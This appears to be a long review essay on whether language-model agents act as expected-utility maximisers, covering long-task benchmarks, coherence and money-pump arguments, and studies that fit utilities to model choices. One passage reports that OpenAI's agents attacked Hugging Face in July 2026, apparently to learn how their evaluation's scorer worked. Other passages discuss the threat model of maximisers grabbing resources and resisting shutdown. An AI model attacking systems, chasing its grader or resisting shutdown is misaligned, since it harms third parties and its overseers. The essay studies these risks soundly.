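The failures are more striking because the tasks were simple. A few lines of ordinary code could keep two numbers near 100, and the models did so themselves in the early steps. The results are good evidence that a model that does well early in a long task may still fail later. They are much weaker evidence that language models have a hidden tendency to maximise. Pihlakas and colleagues claimed in their original post that the models' underlying mechanisms still seemed biased towards a single, unlimited objective. The paper is right to be more cautious about mechanisms, although its abstract still describes the models' "effective objective" as shifting towards maximisation.

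### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is a more realistic test in which language-model agents run a simulated vending machine business. An agent orders stock, tracks inventory, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each task is easy, but a run can involve more than 20 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into what Backlund and Petersson call "meltdown" loops, from which they rarely recovered. As in the potato simulations, the failures had no clear connection with the context window filling up, so a shortage of memory probably didn't cause them.

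The agents that Backlund and Petersson describe failed in a very different way, though, by losing track of the business. Profit is the kind of open-ended goal that worries people about maximisers, and a runaway optimiser might have pursued it by charging outrageous prices or cheating its suppliers. An agent that has forgotten its orders is bad at pursuing profit, and it is hard to see it as pursuing some other quantity instead.

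Pihlakas asked for examples like these, and for counterexamples in which an agent works on a long task without switching to runaway behaviour. *Vending-Bench* supports his claim that long tasks reveal failures that short ones miss. It supports less strongly his claim that the failures resemble maximisation, because its agents broke down in several unrelated ways.

Pihlakas and colleagues also cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which language models played slot machines. The study found that the models went bankrupt much more often when they could choose their own targets and bet sizes. The models chased their losses, as human gamblers do, and Pihlakas suspects that this too may come from continuing a past pattern. This study is closer to the potato simulations, since in both the behaviour escalated while the results got worse.

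*AutoVend* (2026), a similar benchmark, describes two later versions of the vending test. Vending-Bench 2 is longer, lasting a simulated year, and in Arena several agents compete, each with one machine. *AutoVend* also notes that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. A high profit could come from a maximiser that plans every purchase to increase its expected earnings, or from an agent that has learned ordinary good habits of shopkeeping. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change the situation, for example by making a familiar habit unprofitable, and see whether the agent adapts.

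Some agents seem to pay close attention to a score. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that they seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked. By contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku was shown its score after every harvest but did nothing to improve it for ninety steps.

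## Whether capable software must maximise expected utility

The models in those simulations were small, and ignoring a score for ninety steps could simply be incompetence. Some writers on AI safety expect more capable software to act as an expected-utility maximiser, however its developers build it. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. Unless some utility function represents an agent as maximising expected utility, the agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, meaning a course of action that another available course beats in some circumstances and never does worse than.
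2. Sufficiently capable agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will act as expected-utility maximisers.

This is called a coherence argument, because its defenders call an agent "coherent" if a utility function represents it in this way. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces the argument to Omohundro's work on basic drives and credits Yudkowsky with developing it, but adds that Yudkowsky's views are more nuanced. The argument is ambitious because it assumes almost nothing about how the software works. Writers who accept it usually also predict that such agents will acquire resources and resist being switched off.

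### Money pumps

The usual argument for the first step uses a money pump, a series of trades that each appeal to the agent but together leave it worse off. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. Suppose it will pay a penny for any swap it likes. Starting with an apple, it swaps the apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple. It then has an apple again and three pennies fewer. A thousand rounds would cost it $30, which it could have kept by refusing every offer. No utility function fits these preferences, because the apple's utility would have to be higher than itself.

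Breaking the independence axiom can cost money too. Suppose a woman with preferences like those in the Allais paradox holds 34 of a hundred numbered tickets, each of which pays $2,400 if its number is drawn. She would rather have 33 of them pay $2,500 and the other pay nothing, so she gives a dealer a penny to change the prizes. The dealer then draws a number and tells her only whether it is one of hers. If it isn't, she wins nothing, as she would have without the change, and has lost a penny. If it is, she has a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500 but would rather have $2,400 for certain, so she pays another penny to change the prizes back, which leaves her two pennies worse off than if she had never traded.

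She could avoid this loss by looking ahead and refusing the first change. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson therefore constructs more elaborate pumps, meant to work even on agents that know every offer in advance. But his pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so his case for those conditions depends heavily on whether agents must have complete preferences.

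### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of the results usually cited shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid guaranteed losses. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but it doesn't involve trades or losses. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they apply to agents whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability, and they don't constrain preferences.

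The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that capable software must maximise expected utility. Under this theorem, a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of non-zero probabilities to all possible circumstances. But the theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

Thornley argues that an agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it has to end up with one of the two things it is offered, because an agent can lack a preference in two ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot as soon as you add a dollar to it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when you add a dollar to the egg. She may pick one arbitrarily without considering them equally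 good. Thornley calls this second kind of lack of preference a preferential gap.

Thornley credits the philosopher Ruth Chang with a money pump for agents with gaps. The agent prefers the egg (A) to the egg with a one-dollar fee (A-minus), but has no preference between the album (B) and either of them. It starts with A. Since it doesn't prefer A to B, it might swap A for B. Since it doesn't prefer B to A-minus, it might then swap B for A-minus, and so have paid a dollar to get its own egg back.

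The agent might make both swaps, but its preferences don't force it to make either. Thornley suggests that the agent should never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has given up A won't accept A-minus, so it keeps the album. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it never preferred A-minus to the album. It still has no view on whether the egg is better than the album, so its preferences remain incomplete and no utility function represents them.

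Thornley shows that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down X in order to choose between Y and Z, and the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. The agent must then take Z, which goes against its preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. If it does, then by transitivity Z is also worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept X.

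The rule does require memory. Two agents with the same preferences may act differently when offered A-minus for the album, because only one of them previously gave up the egg. But software can easily keep a record of the offers it has refused.

### What counts as a theorem

Part of the resulting dispute was about words. *Let's look for coherence theorems* suggests that the term "coherence theorem" may have been unfortunate, since readers argued about what it covered. Thornley answered that people could use the term for whatever they liked, and the first step would still be false. He is right that the name doesn't matter here, because a theorem that assumes complete preferences cannot show that agents without them will suffer losses.

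*Let's look for coherence theorems* also tests the first step on agents with a simple goal. In its example, somebody secretly chooses a whole number. The player can either pass, and nothing happens, or name a number. She loses if she names the secret number and wins if she names any other. Passing is not a dominated strategy, because any number she names might be the secret one.

But no expected-utility maximiser would pass. Suppose losing is a million times as bad as winning is good. There are infinitely many numbers, so whatever probabilities the player assigns, some number has less than one chance in ten million of being the secret one. If she names it, the risk of losing lowers her expected utility by less than a tenth of the value of a win, so playing is better than passing. Passing therefore never maximises expected utility, even though it is undominated.

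This counterexample depends on the endless supply of numbers. If there were only ten, passing would be best for someone who thought them equally likely and considered losing more than nine times as bad as winning was good. *Let's look for coherence theorems* leaves open whether the first step holds for games with a fixed maximum length. It also doesn't say how much a player gives up by passing. One commenter objected that a player who turns down every good bet because she might lose seems to be making a mistake, even if no other strategy strictly dominates hers.

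A player who declines a bet whatever the odds treats a loss as infinitely bad, which breaks the continuity axiom. Bales finds the same weakness in money-pump arguments, because nobody has found a pump that guarantees a loss to an agent that breaks continuity. In the closest case, an agent will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of disaster, another to remove a 1% risk, and another to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. This may be a poor use of money, but each penny buys a reduction in risk that the agent wants.

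### Two people and a pizza

A stronger reply to Thornley concerns what agents with gaps in their preferences would do if they could change themselves. John Wentworth once argued that a group of agents with different goals could avoid exploitation without having a single utility function. He and David Lorell reversed this conclusion in *Why Not Subagents?*, partly in response to Thornley's proposal for using incomplete preferences to build AI that people can safely shut down. Under that proposal, an AI with a preference gap between running for a long time and running for a short time might not give anything up to influence when it is switched off.

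Wentworth and Lorell imagine sharing a pizza. They start with one topping and occasionally get the chance to swap it for another, but either of them can veto a swap. For three of the toppings, their utilities are:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so as a pair they do too. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair has no preference between anchovy and either of the others.

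Suppose there is a 20% chance that John and David will have a mushroom pizza and be offered anchovy, and a 40% chance that they will have an anchovy pizza and be offered pepperoni, with no other offers. If they both give up their vetoes, John gains 0.6 units of expected utility, but David gains nothing, because his 20% chance of gaining 2 units cancels his 40% chance of losing 1. If the second offer were any more likely, David would lose expected utility.

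They can fix this by tossing a coin in advance. John gives up his veto, and David gives up his only if the coin lands heads. Each swap then happens with 20% probability. The chance of anchovy stays the same, 20 percentage points move from mushroom to pepperoni, and both men gain 0.2. After the toss, a utility function can represent the pair's choices. If the coin lands heads, they rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If it lands tails, pepperoni and anchovy tie.

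Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same trick works whenever an agent prefers one option to another but lacks a preference between either of them and a third. Such an agent would do better by its own standards if it filled that gap, so they expect it to make a contract, bind itself or alter its own code until a utility function represents its preferences.

They acknowledge several problems with the argument. Their pizza eaters think carefully about the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they consider each swap. The argument also requires both men to agree on how likely the offers are, and a topping's value may change as the chances to swap it run out. They present the argument as a sketch that they hope someone else will make rigorous.

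A pair could also get the gain without permanently completing any preferences. If they planned the whole evening in advance, they could decide which offers to accept and prefer the plan with more pepperoni. They would act that evening like someone with a settled view of anchovy, but could plan around a different view the next evening. So the argument gives good reason to expect a far-sighted agent to behave consistently within a plan, but weaker reason to expect it to adopt one utility function and keep it. The case for a permanent change is strongest when a developer, or training, sets the preferences of an agent that cannot plan ahead for itself.

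### Whether capable agents avoid being exploited

The second step sounds much safer than the first. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, companies will drop systems that waste money, and AI itself may help find the remaining mistakes. Bales accepts that these efforts and pressures would probably make a system less exploitable, but he doubts that they would remove every opportunity for exploitation.

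Company boards operate under fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even though each member's preferences are consistent. Boards keep voting this way, presumably because such cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other advantages. Bales also mentions research suggesting that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. A more intelligent creature notices more distinctions, so its preferences have more ways to conflict.

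A money pump does no harm unless somebody operates it, and that person must know the agent's preferences, own the things it wants and be willing to take advantage of it. Someone that determined could also lie to the agent or threaten it, and coherent preferences offer little protection against either. An investor with coherent preferences can still lose everything to someone who knows more about the stock market.

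Avoiding every possible pump also has drawbacks. The same effort could go into teaching the agent about finance, and exact maximisation takes an impractical amount of computation. Bales adds another drawback, which arises when an AI with circular preferences designs its successor. Suppose the agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples builds a successor that prefers apples to quinces, so that nobody can pump it. The successor may then pay to swap a quince for an apple, which is a worse outcome by its creator's preferences.

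These considerations make it implausible that a capable agent would satisfy the axioms everywhere, including in trades that nobody will ever offer it. It is more likely to avoid losses that are frequent, large and easy to notice. The considerations don't show how exploitable such an agent would be.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Even if both steps were true, the conclusion might be uninformative. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah accepts that, by coherence arguments, an agent should maximise expected utility, but denies that this leads to any particular kind of behaviour. He assigns a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent does exactly what its policy prescribes, and 0 to every other. Following any policy then yields the maximum utility, so every agent is an expected-utility maximiser.

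Shah's example is a robot that just twitches. It maximises the utility function that gives 1 to precisely those twitches, but it has no reason to acquire resources or stop anyone from unplugging it. A robot whose goal was to twitch as many times as possible would have reason to do both, since it can't twitch after it has broken down, but it could be indistinguishable from the first robot until somebody tried to unplug it.

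The construction also answers the money-pump argument. Bales considers an agent that pays three pennies to trade one fruit for another until it holds the fruit it started with. An observer can suppose that it gives one fruit the highest utility at the first moment, another at the second and a third at the last. On this description, the agent paid for what it wanted at each moment and got it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives a more familiar case. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has less money and is back where she started, but the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted to spend some time in Paris.

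Whether a strategy is dominated depends on what the agent cares about. If it can care about any detail of its history, no behaviour is a mistake, and calling it a maximiser predicts nothing. Paying for a series of trades that leads back to the same fruit is a mistake for an agent that cares only about which fruit it ends up with, but the assumption that it cares only about that needs to be justified.

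*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes distinguishing real goals from contrived ones by what best predicts a system's behaviour. A program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts Shah's twitching robot perfectly, and is much shorter than one that models the universe and works out which movements maximise Shah's utility function. By contrast, the easiest way to predict a chess engine's next move is often to think about how to win. Shah replied that this test would also count his relatives' laptops as having goals, since people without technical knowledge often predict a laptop best by imagining that it wants something. He was still happy for people to base arguments about AI risk on this kind of goal-directed behaviour, but objected to their trying to derive it from mathematics alone.

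Wentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, instead restricts what the utility function can depend on. The agent moves between states over a fixed number of steps, with no chance involved, and assigns value only to the final state. Suppose a robot can move from any room of a house to any other at each step, but always stays where it is. Staying in the kitchen is optimal only if the kitchen is at least as good as the bedroom, and staying in the bedroom is optimal only if the reverse is true. The same holds for any other pair of rooms, so the robot's behaviour is optimal from every starting room only if all the rooms are equally good.

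Wentworth's theorem generalises this. The policies that can be optimal only if every final state has the same value are exactly those whose inconsistent choices link all the final states together. The proof involves no trades or adversary, so it holds even though nobody is running money pumps. The theorem also extends to nearly optimal agents. If staying put is never more than a small amount worse than the best policy, no two rooms can differ in value by more than that amount.

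This theorem connects behaviour to utility, and it excludes Shah's construction because the robot receives no reward for its actions along the way. Wentworth shows that this restriction is essential, because if earlier steps could be rewarded, any policy would again be optimal for some set of rewards. He calls the theorem a toy because it leaves out uncertainty. The proof would no longer work if the robot didn't know which room it was in.

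It doesn't answer Thornley, though, because it infers preferences from choices. A robot with a preference gap between the kitchen and the bedroom might stay in whichever room it was in. Wentworth's method treats this as proof that the rooms are equally good, but the robot has lost nothing that it cares about. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* also asked why we should expect a superintelligence to belong to the restricted class the theorem describes, agents that care about distant results. The theorem gives no reason to think that capable agents will be like that.

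### Coherence as a pressure

Grace accepts Shah's logic but thinks it answers the wrong question. Coherence could matter by making some behaviour more likely, even if it makes none impossible. She also argues that whether an agent is coherent depends on what is going on inside it, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function that makes it look coherent.

Her example is a program called Assistant-Bot, which offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original membership offered. If Assistant-Bot's aim is simply to agree to things, it has done well. But if it is trying to get its user a good membership and save money, and it weights these aims differently from one decision to the next, it has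 a reason to change, and its developers have an even stronger reason to change it. Competition may also favour assistants that don't waste money.

Grace compares this to two parked cars, each containing a couple. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other is arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second is likely to drive off.

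Grace expects agents that resolve such conflicts to end up with tidier versions of the goals they started with. An agent that will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is much less likely to start caring about riding dolphins or making one exact sequence of purchases. Since conflicting aims waste effort, the reformed agent should also pursue its goals more effectively. This is plausible, though Grace presents it as a guess about how preferences change.

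She doesn't know how strong the pressure to be consistent is. Humans have lived with it for hundreds of thousands of years and still give inconsistent answers to the Allais paradox. AI Impacts adds that an agent will reform itself only if it can detect its inconsistency, expects to lose enough to care, takes the loss as a reason to change and can alter its own preferences. An agent with nothing like preferences would not be under this pressure, although its developers might be.

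Shah largely agreed with this version of the argument. Replying to Grace, he wrote that an agent with some drive towards simple outcomes may well become more consistent and effective in pursuing them. His earlier claim was that intelligence alone does not give an agent such a drive. He questioned whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about anything.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that Grace hadn't explained what a preference inside a real agent is. He compared expected utility to the health points of a character in a computer game, who dies when the points run out. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but a surgeon designing an artificial liver should not try to maximise its health points. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a proof that good doctors should use health points to decide whom to treat first would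 be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it could help with that decision, just as utilities help economists, but not with understanding how a liver works.

A third commenter, adamShimi, thought the mistake was to treat every utility function as equally meaningful. A function that rewards only one exact sequence of events doesn't look like a goal. He hoped that assumptions about how agents think would rule out enough functions that maximising one of the rest would capture most of what people mean by having a goal. Ngo was doubtful, because early AI researchers had spent decades trying to turn concepts into mathematical formulas and had failed badly. Nobody in the exchange worked out which functions would remain.

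### What Bales keeps

Bales concludes that the argument from exploitation fails because some axioms have no money pump, capable agents need not be immune to the pumps that exist, and acting as a maximiser is compatible with any behaviour. He still thinks parts of the argument can support a more modest one.

One could drop continuity, since some mathematical models of choice do without it, or keep it as a simplifying assumption, as economists often do. Bales is less troubled than Thornley by incomplete preferences. He suspects that a money pump for completeness works if the aim is only to model an agent's behaviour, although he doesn't argue the point. The prediction about capable agents would also become weaker. Pressure to avoid losses would push them towards acting like maximisers, mainly in situations they meet often and especially where somebody might actually exploit them.

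The conclusion would then need a premise about what the agents' utility functions contain. That premise might come from how developers train current systems, or from an argument that capable agents will tend to have simple goals. Bales gives the example of an agent that gets one unit of utility for every game of chess won, anywhere and at any time. This goal has no natural limit, so the agent would have good reason to acquire resources and keep itself running. But the prediction would depend mostly on knowing the goal. Bales wonders whether studying what goals AI systems will have would be more useful than refining the mathematics, and he recommends using several kinds of model together.

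Money-pump arguments show that some inconsistent preferences can lead to a guaranteed loss, but they do not show that avoiding such losses requires a utility function. A competent agent has reason to avoid the losses it is likely to meet, but neither this nor the money-pump arguments determine what it will want. For example, a route planner that never sends a driver round in circles avoids this kind of inconsistency on its own roads, but that does not give it a use for unrelated resources such as a steelworks.

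## How well expected utility describes the language models in use

Coherence arguments are about what capable software in general must be like, but researchers can also test whether a particular system behaves like a maximiser. Language models are convenient subjects because they will answer thousands of questions about which of two outcomes they prefer. A utility function fitted to the answers is a goal only in the sense that an observer can use it to describe the model's behaviour. Some utility function fits any behaviour, so the fit is interesting only if the function also predicts data that the researcher didn't use to fit it.

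### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) developed the method that later studies adapted. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". Each pair appeared in both orders to cancel out any habit of picking the first option, so a model that always replied "A" would look indifferent.

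Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the method has to allow for noise. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random number with a bell-shaped distribution, which has a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the language model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

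where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-shaped variable falls below z. If both variances are 0.5 and the means differ by 1, the language model chooses the better outcome about 84% of the time. If the means differ by 2, it does so about 98% of the time.

With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues asked mainly about those likely to be most informative. A computer then searched for the means and variances that best matched the recorded choices, and the researchers tested the fitted utilities on pairs they had kept out of the fit. If the utilities predict the choices in those pairs well, a single ranking accounts for most of the model's choices.

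The gaps between these utilities come from how reliably the model chooses, whereas the gaps for the walker with the umbrella came from the gambles she would accept. Someone might pick $101 over $100 every time without caring much about the extra dollar, so a large gap here doesn't have to mean a strong preference. A good fit to choices between outcomes that are certain therefore doesn't show that the model evaluates gambles by their expected utility, which needs a separate test.

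### The claim that fit improves with scale

Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models, whose preferences were also more transitive. If a model chose at random between every pair, a quarter of triples of outcomes would form a cycle, like the one with apples, pears and quinces. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%.

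"Utility Engineering" tested the expected-utility property with lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. It fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were an ordinary outcome, then compared this with the lottery's expected utility, calculated from the utilities of its prizes. The difference was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. The same trend appeared when models had to supply the probabilities themselves, as when they compared a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates.

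They also asked the models open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is harder to achieve than 60% accuracy on two-way choices, because there were more than two options, but the utilities still failed to predict many answers.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Some of the fitted values are disturbing. For outcomes involving N lives in a given country, they fitted the utility curve U = a ln N + b, and calculated that GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This rate would arise if, for example, a were 1 for both countries and b were 2.3 higher for Japan. Ten times as many American lives would then be needed to reach the same utility, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

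These curves have diminishing returns, so they look less like the paperclip maximiser's utility function than one might fear. The question format also limits what the results can show, because a model with no view on a pair must still choose. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how decisively models answered, which can't distinguish a settled ranking from a habit of giving firm answers.

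### Whether the preferred outcomes motivate the models

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ask whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly. They fitted utilities to seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, in four domains: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. In the first three, the outcomes were lives saved, such as 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from a named country. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices very well, with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a low of 0.889 across the 28 fits.

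The models then did four kinds of writing: essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese to English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund some outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three language-model judges compared the two entries without seeing the promise. Zhou and Ackerman collected 8,400 comparisons and ran three further contrasts to check that the models could change the quality of their writing and that the judges would notice.

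| Contrast between the two prompts | Entry counted as the winner | Win rate, ignoring ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome ranked high or low by the model | High-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| With or without an appeal to try hard | With the appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or none mentioned | Harmful outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

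The high-ranked outcome made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the appeal to try hard helped in 25 of them. Larger gaps in fitted utility didn't produce larger effects either. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

A maximiser could in principle produce the results in the first row of the table. If it had no reason to save effort and preferred even the low-ranked outcome to no outcome, it would do its best in both cases. But these models weren't doing their best, because when offered high-ranked outcomes they did no better than with the ordinary prompt, and they did clearly better with a plain appeal. A maximiser that wanted the sponsor's money to go to the pandas would have used that spare ability.

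Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor. The harmful outcomes did affect their writing, so they weren't ignoring the promise altogether, but that effect could be a habit learned from training against harmful requests. The interval is also consistent with a small effect of two or three percentage points, and Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most expensive models.

They cite a related study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. Together with the question about the burning museum, this suggests that fitted utilities predict decisions similar to the questions used to fit them. They are a poor guide to how hard a language model will work, which an expected-utility model would have to predict in order to predict runaway behaviour.

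### Improving one option

If you would choose a holiday in Cardiff over one in Bangkok, you should still choose Cardiff when that trip includes a better hotel. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether language models choose this way. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps from least to most desirable. They checked the ladders and kept 100, then asked models to choose between every step and each of 30 other outcomes, repeating each question 20 times. As an outcome improves, a model should never become less likely to choose it over the same alternative.

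Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the ladder comparisons passed. The pass rate ranged from 10.1% for a model with no training after its initial text prediction to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. The models did understand the ladders, since they picked the better step 97.3% of the time on average when they compared two steps of the same ladder directly.

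The test is very strict. Suppose the true chance of choosing an outcome rises from 50% to 55% between two steps. With 20 trials at each step, luck alone will make the model choose that outcome less often at the second step in nearly a third of cases. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this randomness by setting the models to give their most probable answer. They also found that most comparisons had a clear upward trend, which means many of the failures were local dips in a broadly sensible pattern.

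The test is too easy in one respect. A model that rejects all seven versions of an outcome still passes, because its win rate never falls. Opus 4.6's win rates changed unusually little from one step to the next, so some of its high score may reflect indifference to the improvements.

Larger models were not consistently more coherent in these results. Without reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed 25.3% of comparisons, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size, which holds for this family. But reasoning lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

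### Rankings and dollar amounts

A model can rank outcomes consistently without giving consistent answers about how much better one is than another. Suppose it rates flight Y as worth $50 more than flight X, Z as worth $50 more than Y, and Z as worth $30 more than X. The ranking is transitive, with Z first and X last. But the first two ratings imply that Z is worth $100 more than X, so no assignment of dollar values fits all three. The least-squares fit misses each rating by about $23.

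Any three numbers in the right order represent the ranking but, as with the umbrella, expected utility also depends on the gaps between them.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, directly tested the dollar amounts that models give. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a written description of a person's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels. In some questions, they asked how much the person would pay for one item. In others, they listed two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the two.

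The answers to the two kinds of question should agree. If the person would pay $400 for a room listed at $300 and $450 for one listed at $380, the first room leaves her $100 better off and the second $70, so the second would have to be $30 cheaper to be equally attractive. If a model's answer is that the second room could cost $10 more, its answers are inconsistent, and software that relied on them would book a different room depending on which kind of question it used.

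Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers, so that ordinary noise would not count as inconsistency. They then found the dollar values that best fitted all the averages. For every model, they rejected the claim that one utility function explained all its answers. The typical remaining error was 1.6–6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9–44.9% for hotels. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in 2.1–12.5% of comparisons.

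For flights, the errors are small enough that a single utility function would be a useful approximation. The study assumes that each dollar paid lowers the person's utility by the same amount, and it has no human answers for comparison, although people are also inconsistent about prices. Its questions are about somebody else's preferences, so it is better evidence about whether a model's judgments have the structure of a utility function than about whether the model has preferences of its own.

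### Consistent errors and random ones

When a model does the wrong thing, it may be pursuing the wrong goal or it may simply be erratic. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much each contributes to the error. They ran models at least 30 times on the same task and divided the error into squared bias and variance, much as in the formula for set-point goals, except that the variance here comes from differences between runs. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". A maximiser with the wrong goal should make the same mistake every time, so its error-incoherence should be close to zero.

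Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and safety questions. On tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions, their errors were more incoherent, meaning that variance made up a larger share of the error. Harder tasks take longer, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same task. The long attempts were more incoherent, even though their average success was similar.

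The effect of model size was mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. One would not expect this if a wrong but stable goal were the main danger.

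However, an agent can perform very well and still have a high share of variance in its error. Suppose an agent's code should pass a single test and does so with probability p. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). They add up to 1 − p, so variance makes up a fraction p of the error. An agent whose pass rate rises from 50% to 90% therefore also goes from 50% to 90% incoherent. Hägele and colleagues used this kind of score for software repairs, summed over many tests, and a different measure for multiple-choice questions. The share of variance describes the failures that remain and doesn't show how common they are.

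Variance between runs does not mean that each run is aimless. The *BioBlue* runaways would look erratic if averaged together, although each kept pushing one quantity. Bias is equally ambiguous, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a misconception rather than a goal.

Averaging several answers can reduce variance. If squared bias is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, variance makes up 80% of the error. Averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 0.04, which is half of the new total error of 0.08. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. But an agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

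They expect failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than determined pursuit of the wrong goal. But they note that their tasks had clear targets, so a badly chosen training objective played little part. If the objective were badly chosen, a more capable model might make fewer random errors and pursue the wrong thing more consistently. Russell's warning about omitted variables concerns this situation, so the experiments are weak evidence against that warning.

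### Limited computation

An exact maximiser would have to search an impractical number of plans and update its beliefs about every possible state of the world. Just 300 unknown yes-or-no facts allow about 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A language model instead produces one token at a time, with a limited amount of calculation for each.

Levine describes an alternative from neuroscience that suits agents with limited computing power. The agent keeps its beliefs within a simple family and has a goal distribution g, which gives high probability to the observations the agent "wants". It chooses actions whose expected results would be least surprising under g, where the surprise of an observation x is −log g(x). An animal that gives nearly all the probability to a body temperature of 37 degrees finds cold surprising and looks for warmth. Minimising expected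 surprise is the same as maximising expected utility with u = log g. Unlike a plain expected-utility maximiser, though, the agent also values information for its own sake, one step ahead, as a substitute that takes less computation than planning everything it might do with that information later.

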